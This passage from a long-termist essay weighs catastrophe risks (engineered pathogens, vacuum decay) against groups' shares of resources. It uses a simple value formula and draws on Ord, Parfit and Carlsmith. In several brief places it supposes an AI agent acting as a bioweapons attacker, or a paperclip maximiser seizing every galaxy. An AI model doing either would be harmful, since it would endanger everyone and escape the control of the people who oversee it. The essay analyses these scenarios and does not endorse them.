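People with training or organised support may be a greater concern than novices. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information, while organised groups can pool their skills and equipment to use it. States gain relatively less because they already have experts, but a small improvement may matter more in their hands. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported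 biological weapons development. Unlike the people in the trial, these scientists were trained.

An AI could also be the attacker. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials or releasing a pathogen on its own.

### Vacuum decay

A pathogen needs hosts, so even the worst one would leave something behind. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Carlsmith's talk that vacuum decay might allow agents with few resources to destroy everything.

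Physicists do not know whether empty space is in its lowest possible energy state. If it is not, a small region could in principle drop to a lower one, then expand at almost the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Current measurements are compatible with this, but suggest that it would take vastly longer than the present age of the universe to happen by itself. Nobody knows whether any technology could trigger it. Cosmic rays have long collided with more energy than human accelerators can produce, apparently without triggering it.

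If someone could trigger a general catastrophe, holding a large share of resources would offer no protection. An actor with a billionth of the world's resources could destroy everyone else's, and copying the strategy would be pointless. Greenblatt concluded that policing would be needed wherever anyone could trigger one. A race to settle space would make policing harder, because the fastest ships might leave before anyone had worked out how to police their passengers.

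### Stopping a minority without copying it

Christiano argues that a large coalition can stop destructive minorities without copying them. For example, a city responds to arson by paying for fire engines and detectives, and it can spend far more on these than an arsonist can spend on setting fires.

Governments have begun adding safeguards against biological weapons. The United States has imposed new rules on orders of synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts praised with reservations, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* puts the lab's funding at £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The article also cites RAND's advice to combine several safeguards, such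 as limits on access, screening of materials and detection of misuse, because no single one is enough.

Four safeguards that each stop 90% of attempts would together let through only one in 10,000 if they failed independently. But they may share a weakness. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that insiders can bypass checks on identity and authorisation, and someone who belongs to a trusted laboratory might pass several safeguards at once.

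A majority's greater wealth also counts for less when a single successful attack can cause a catastrophe. If 100 people a year tried to cause one and each would succeed unless stopped, a police force that caught 99% of them would still miss one every year. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage in biology, because a pathogen can spread faster than researchers can develop a cure. Defenders can limit the damage as well as prevent attacks. Good masks and clean indoor air would slow many airborne diseases, including those not yet identified.

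Bostrom thinks ordinary policing would not be enough if a technology as dangerous as "easy nukes" appeared. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that records what they do and alerts the authorities to signs of a dangerous project. He acknowledges that such a system could help a tyrant, and he does not recommend building it now. The people who ran it could use it to take resources from everyone else, so a majority that built it to stop one person from destroying the world might lose much of its influence to them.

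## Why keeping one's share is not keeping what one values

A majority deciding whether to build Bostrom's panopticon would have to weigh a lower chance of destruction against a smaller share of influence. It cannot do this by looking at shares alone, because they leave out the chance that everyone dies. In the simplest case, a group can value its prospects as

V = p × s × T,

where p is the chance that the world survives, s is the group's share, and T is the total if the world survives. A group that uses this formula thinks that twice as many resources are twice as good, and that other groups' resources are worth nothing to it. Few people think exactly like that, but the formula is a useful starting point.

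The other two factors, total resources and the chance of survival, can fall while the share stays the same. Suppose a group holds 10% of 100 units and is sure to survive, so V is 10. Then a pandemic halves everyone's resources and leaves a 20% chance that nobody lives through the next decade. The group still has 10%, but V is now 0.8 × 0.1 × 50, or 4.

### How much risk a larger share is worth

Suppose an action raises a group's share by a fraction x, leaves the total alone and carries a probability e of extinction. It multiplies V by (1−e)(1+x), so it is worth taking only if

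(1−e)(1+x) > 1.

If a group can raise its share from 10% to 11%, its proportional gain, x, is 0.1. At a 10% risk of extinction, multiplying the 0.9 chance of survival by 1.1 gives 0.99, so the group loses slightly. The highest risk it should accept is x/(1+x), which is one in eleven, or about 9.1%.

A group with share s of all resources can at most gain the rest. If it gambles for that, it should accept any risk of extinction below 1−s. This limit is 99% for a group with 1% of all resources, and 1% for a group with 99%. Small groups can therefore have reason to be reckless even if they dislike extinction as much as anyone, because they have less to lose and most of the danger falls on others. In the example above, the combined share of the groups that did not choose the gamble falls from 90% to 89%. With the 10% risk of extinction included, their prospects are worth 11% less than before.

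If the action also changes the total by a fraction y, the condition becomes (1−e)(1+x)(1+y) > 1. When C bombed B without capturing anything, C's share rose from 20% to 20.5%, but the total fell by 12%. Multiplying 1.025 by 0.88 gives about 0.9, so C ended up about a tenth worse off despite its larger share.

### The case for watching only shares

Christiano has an argument for ignoring T. Crudely, he writes, the long-run outcome depends on how much influence each set of preferences has and on which outcomes are possible. He thinks people today hardly affect what is possible, because that depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can reach yet. Settling space sooner would give access to more of them, but our decisions move the date of settlement only by decades, while astronomical events take millions of millennia. If he is right, T is nearly fixed, and apart from shares of influence, people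 can change only p, which he mentions as an exception.

The longer we wait, the less of the universe we can affect. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so distant galaxies keep passing the point beyond which even light sent from here could never reach them. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that the region we could still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, and that its volume shrinks by about one part in five billion each year.

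| Delay before setting out | Galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |

At this rate, a thirty-year delay loses about six parts in a billion. One percentage point of extinction risk is as large a loss as a delay of 50 million years. The yearly loss amounts to several galaxies, but in *The Precipice* (2020) Ord argued that only the relative loss matters. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved our chance of surviving until launch by more than one part in five billion.

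The percentages are much the same for ships travelling at 2% to 100% of the speed of light. But they depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on this model, and that someone would have to redo the analysis if the model is wrong.

Ord's figures strongly support Christiano's claim about timing. They give less support to the broader claim that T is nearly fixed, because people might also waste the resources they reach. Christiano expects groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually, since otherwise there would be changes they would all prefer. He admits that bargaining could fail. Wei Dai replied that coordination could be hard, especially across space. If it failed, a race to settle the stars could burn far more resources than a few decades' delay would lose.

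The speed of the ships matters too. A ship that always travels at half the speed of light gets half as far as light can, so it can reach about an eighth of the volume. A civilisation that permanently used ships half as fast as the ones it could have built would lose seven eighths of the galaxies it could have reached, more than it would lose by waiting a billion years.

### Collapse with recovery

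Suppose a pandemic kills half of every population and civilisation takes 10,000 years to regain its present level. By Ord's estimate, the delay makes about two millionths of the reachable galaxies unreachable. If all groups recover equally well, their shares are unchanged, and V is almost the same as if the pandemic had never happened, even though four billion people have died and hundreds of generations have lived in poverty. This is a good reason to doubt that V measures everything people care about.

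Ord's estimate covers only the delay. If the survivors have a 95% chance of ever rebuilding, the expected loss is 5%, which is 25,000 times the loss from the delay. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people would probably recover even from a very severe collapse, but he worried that they would find little easily mined coal left to industrialise with. There isn't much evidence. Societies have recovered from many local collapses, but usually with neighbours who still had seeds, tools and books.

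A long recovery could also change what the group's heirs want. If they no longer care about the group's aims, their 10% share is worth little by the group's standards. Christiano does not worry much about this kind of drift among humans. His own values came from a long line of people who each gave way to their successors, so he is inclined to trust the next generation in the same way. That seems reasonable for ordinary cultural change, but 10,000 years of hardship might produce people whose values he would find much harder to accept.

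How much value a delay destroys also depends on whether it postpones humanity's end. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws humanity's value at each moment as a curve and treats the area under it as the value of the whole future. Suppose humanity has ten centuries left, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, for a total of 55, and a collapse inserts a century worth nothing at the start. If humanity still ends ten centuries from now, the final century is lost and the total falls to 45. If the end also comes a century later, nothing is lost. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* uses this kind of reasoning against the idea that faster progress is always good. Faster progress gains nothing, and may even do harm, if it also brings the end forward, and nobody knows whether it does.

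### Permanent damage and extinction

Permanent damage to the Earth might not reduce the long-run total much if that total consists of distant stars. Suppose mirror bacteria destroyed most ecosystems for good, but some people survived in sealed buildings and their descendants eventually left for other planets. Those descendants could still reach nearly all of the 20 billion galaxies, but the people who stayed on Earth would live among ruined ecosystems.

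The total, T, falls permanently if the damage stops people from ever leaving, or leaves them so disorganised that they waste most of what they find. If T halves, a group has to double its share to be as well off as before, which is impossible for any group that already holds more than half.

Much therefore depends on whether anyone will settle space. Ord says that ships would have to survive for millions of years between groups of galaxies, and that flesh-and-blood humans would find such journeys especially hard. If people stay on Earth, T is whatever the Earth can provide while it remains habitable. A lasting loss of a third of its farmland or fisheries would then mean a lasting loss, for every group, of about a third of whatever depends on them, even if no group's share changed.

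After extinction, a group that held 10% of resources cannot be said to have kept its share, because that share would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If only people die out and AI systems survive, shares still exist, but the human share is zero. Both outcomes have zero value in the formula, unless the people who died would have valued what the AI systems went on to do.

### What the resources are for

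A paperclip maximiser always wants more resources, and it would accept any risk of extinction below 50% to double its holdings. Most people gain much less from doubling what they own. If a woman thinks that twice the income would make her life 10% better, she should accept at most a 9.1% risk of death to get it, and less if she also cares about her children's lives. Two actors with the same share can therefore make opposite decisions about the same gamble, and the one that wants resources without limit will take more dangerous gambles.

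Losses do the most harm to people who have little to spare. In the earlier example of two villages, a flood took 24 units from the larger village and 4 from the smaller one without changing their shares. Anyone who cares about welfare would think the loss of 4 units was worse, because it left the smaller village with barely enough to eat.

How much someone cares about the far future makes an even bigger difference. If they care 1% less about each year than about the year before, half of everything they care about happens in the next 69 years. For them, a collapse that left 500 years empty of value would destroy more than 99% of the value of the future, and a share of a galaxy that nobody will reach for a million years is worth almost nothing. For someone who gives every year equal weight, the same collapse would destroy only a tiny fraction of the future's value.

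Christiano treats what people spend on the present as a one-time loss of long-run influence. Wei Dai thought this too glib. After enough reflection, people might wish they had given the long run much more weight, and by then they could have lost most of the value the universe had to offer.

An actor who cares only about rank can leave T out of the formula. Such a ruler would accept the destruction of half the world's wealth if his country's share rose by a hundredth. He should still refuse any risk of extinction above about 1% for the same gain, because he would have no rank if everyone died. This calculation would not restrain someone who would rather have everyone die than see a rival win.

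### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit closed *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion, so nearly all the people who could ever live would be descendants of the surviving 1%.

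A war that killed 99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave 82 million survivors. If every country lost the same 99%, each would keep its share of world population. On Parfit's view, humanity would have suffered a setback, whereas a war that killed everyone would end human history. But if only people now alive count, the first war does 99% as much harm as the second. The disagreement is over who counts, and facts about the wars cannot settle it.

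Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put questions of this kind to 2,507 members of the British and American public and British students. They agreed that human extinction should be prevented, but they did not think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe humanity could recover from. More of them thought extinction uniquely bad when they were asked about an animal species instead of humans, or were asked to consider the long-term consequences. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths. If a reminder about the long run changes someone's answer, the first answer may have reflected what came to mind more than a settled view about the value of future people.

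*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026) reports similar attitudes in the United States and China. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants. Most wanted governments to spend much more on prevention. But they ranked prevention alongside healthcare, poverty and education, and typically said the risk would have to be about 30% before prevention should come first. Someone who maximised V over the very long run would put it first at a far lower risk. The participants evidently care about the future, but also care a great deal about people who are ill or poor now.

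### Carlsmith on competition

The catastrophes that worry Parfit reduce p and T. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith argued that a different problem may be harder to solve. He distinguished two ways competition could ruin the future, which he thinks people often confuse. In negative-sum competition, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been, as when two countries build huge arsenals that both would rather not pay for. The other problem is the failure of strategy-stealing, when people with good values lose ground to rivals because their values put them at a disadvantage, which could happen even if nothing were wasted.

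Carlsmith considers negative-sum competition the easier problem and is optimistic that people can avoid much of it. Nobody wants the waste, so everyone has a reason to make an agreement, and better technology may make agreements easier to keep. He is more worried about strategy-stealing, which he thinks may well fail in important ways. For example, someone who refuses to lie or torture may lose to someone willing to. The most competitive way to run an economy might involve a great deal of suffering. People who stop to think about whether they are doing the right thing may also fall behind competitors who don't.

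Lukas Finnveden had earlier sorted the failures in Christiano's post along similar lines. First, some goals are easier to gather influence for than others, which lowers the share held by people with the harder goals. Second, Taylor's theorem assumes a zero-sum contest, but real contests are not zero-sum, so the total can shrink. Third, people also want things besides long-run influence, such as staying alive and staying in touch with each other, which is a reason to doubt that V measures what they want at all.

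The two problems don't always correspond to different terms in the formula. Carlsmith's main example of a strategy-stealing failure is a locust-like agent that burns a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Doing so takes share from everyone else and destroys most of what they were competing for.

One commenter thought Carlsmith overestimated the damage locust-like agents would do, because whoever reaches a star first could probably defend it easily against attackers who have to cross enormous distances. The commenter put the chance that defenders have the advantage at about 80%, so even with no precautions, locusts would destroy only about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith had already said in the talk that he was surprised by how confident people are about wars in space. Nobody has fought one, and the most productive structures in space might be too large to dodge an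 attack, so it is hard to know what the 80% is based on. Even if it is right, losing a fifth of the future's value would be worse than most of the catastrophes people plan for.

One audience member pointed out that the assumption might fail in either direction, since bad agents could have scruples and weaknesses too. Carlsmith conceded that he was cheating a little, because he could search all possible values for the one most dangerous to his own, and real competition might never produce it. Another audience member suggested that markets reward goodness by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to what people want in proportion to their wealth, so a market could efficiently serve paperclip makers and staple makers in a world where nobody with money cared about conscious beings.

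Carlsmith gives good reasons for calling negative-sum competition easier to solve, but an easier problem can still do more damage if nobody solves it. France and China kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere for years after the other powers had stopped, and the world survived. If the last country to join an agreement on engineered pathogens joins ten years late, humanity may already be extinct. That would be irreversible, whereas people can sometimes win back a lost share of influence.

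### Guarding the total and ignoring who controls it

Protecting the total while forgetting about shares is just as much of a mistake. If a paperclip maximiser takes over every galaxy without wasting any, p is 1 and T is as large as it could be, but V is zero for everyone who wanted something other than paperclips.

The usual remedy for dangerous competition is to stop it from above, such as by forbidding anyone to create locust-like agents, or by limiting reproduction, military power or the settlement of space. Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said one would overthrow him. People who call for more control usually imagine it being used wisely, but they may get a totalitarian or incompetent version under which nobody can experiment or learn. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this restraint.

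Suppose a surveillance system removes a 10% risk of extinction, but the people who run it use it to cut a group's share from 10% to 5%. With a total of 100 units, the group's V falls from 9 to 5. The group should support the system only if its members expect to keep a share of at least 9%.

The term "existential risk" can make this trade hard to see. *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a forum comment, points out that an existential risk need not be a risk of extinction, and that the term does not distinguish between two quite different ways of affecting the future. A 20% existential risk might consist of a 5% chance that everyone dies and a 15% chance that a tyrant takes over permanently, which would leave humanity a 95% chance of surviving. A policy that removed the 5% by making a tyrant more likely could raise the existential risk while making humanity more likely to survive.

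People faced this choice during the Cold War. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) discussed the argument that if it is better to be red than dead, a country might prefer a policy that made nuclear war less likely even if it made Soviet domination more likely. Whether this follows depends on the probabilities and on how bad domination would be. Suppose nuclear deterrence carries a 10% chance of war and a 10% chance of domination, and giving it up would change these to 5% and 25%. If peace is worth 1 and war 0, giving up deterrence is better when life under domination is worth more than two thirds.

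The same question arises whenever a group compares a larger share with a safer world, because rivals' resources are seldom worth nothing to it. If a unit in other hands is worth a fraction v of a unit in the group's own, the formula becomes

V = p × T × [s + v(1−s)].

When v is 0, this is the original formula. Suppose instead that v is 0.5, perhaps because the rivals also want their children to be healthy and happy. Raising the group's share from 10% to 11% now improves its prospects by only 0.9%, so it should accept an extinction risk of no more than about 0.9%, instead of 9.1%. The surveillance system now raises V from 49.5 to 52.5, even though the group still loses half of its share.

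If the rivals would use their resources to cause suffering, v is negative. With a 10% share and a v of −0.2, the bracket is −0.08, and the group would prefer a smaller total, or none at all. This is the most dangerous result of the formula, because a group that misjudged its rivals could use it to justify destroying everyone. Most human groups have far too much in common for v to be near that low.
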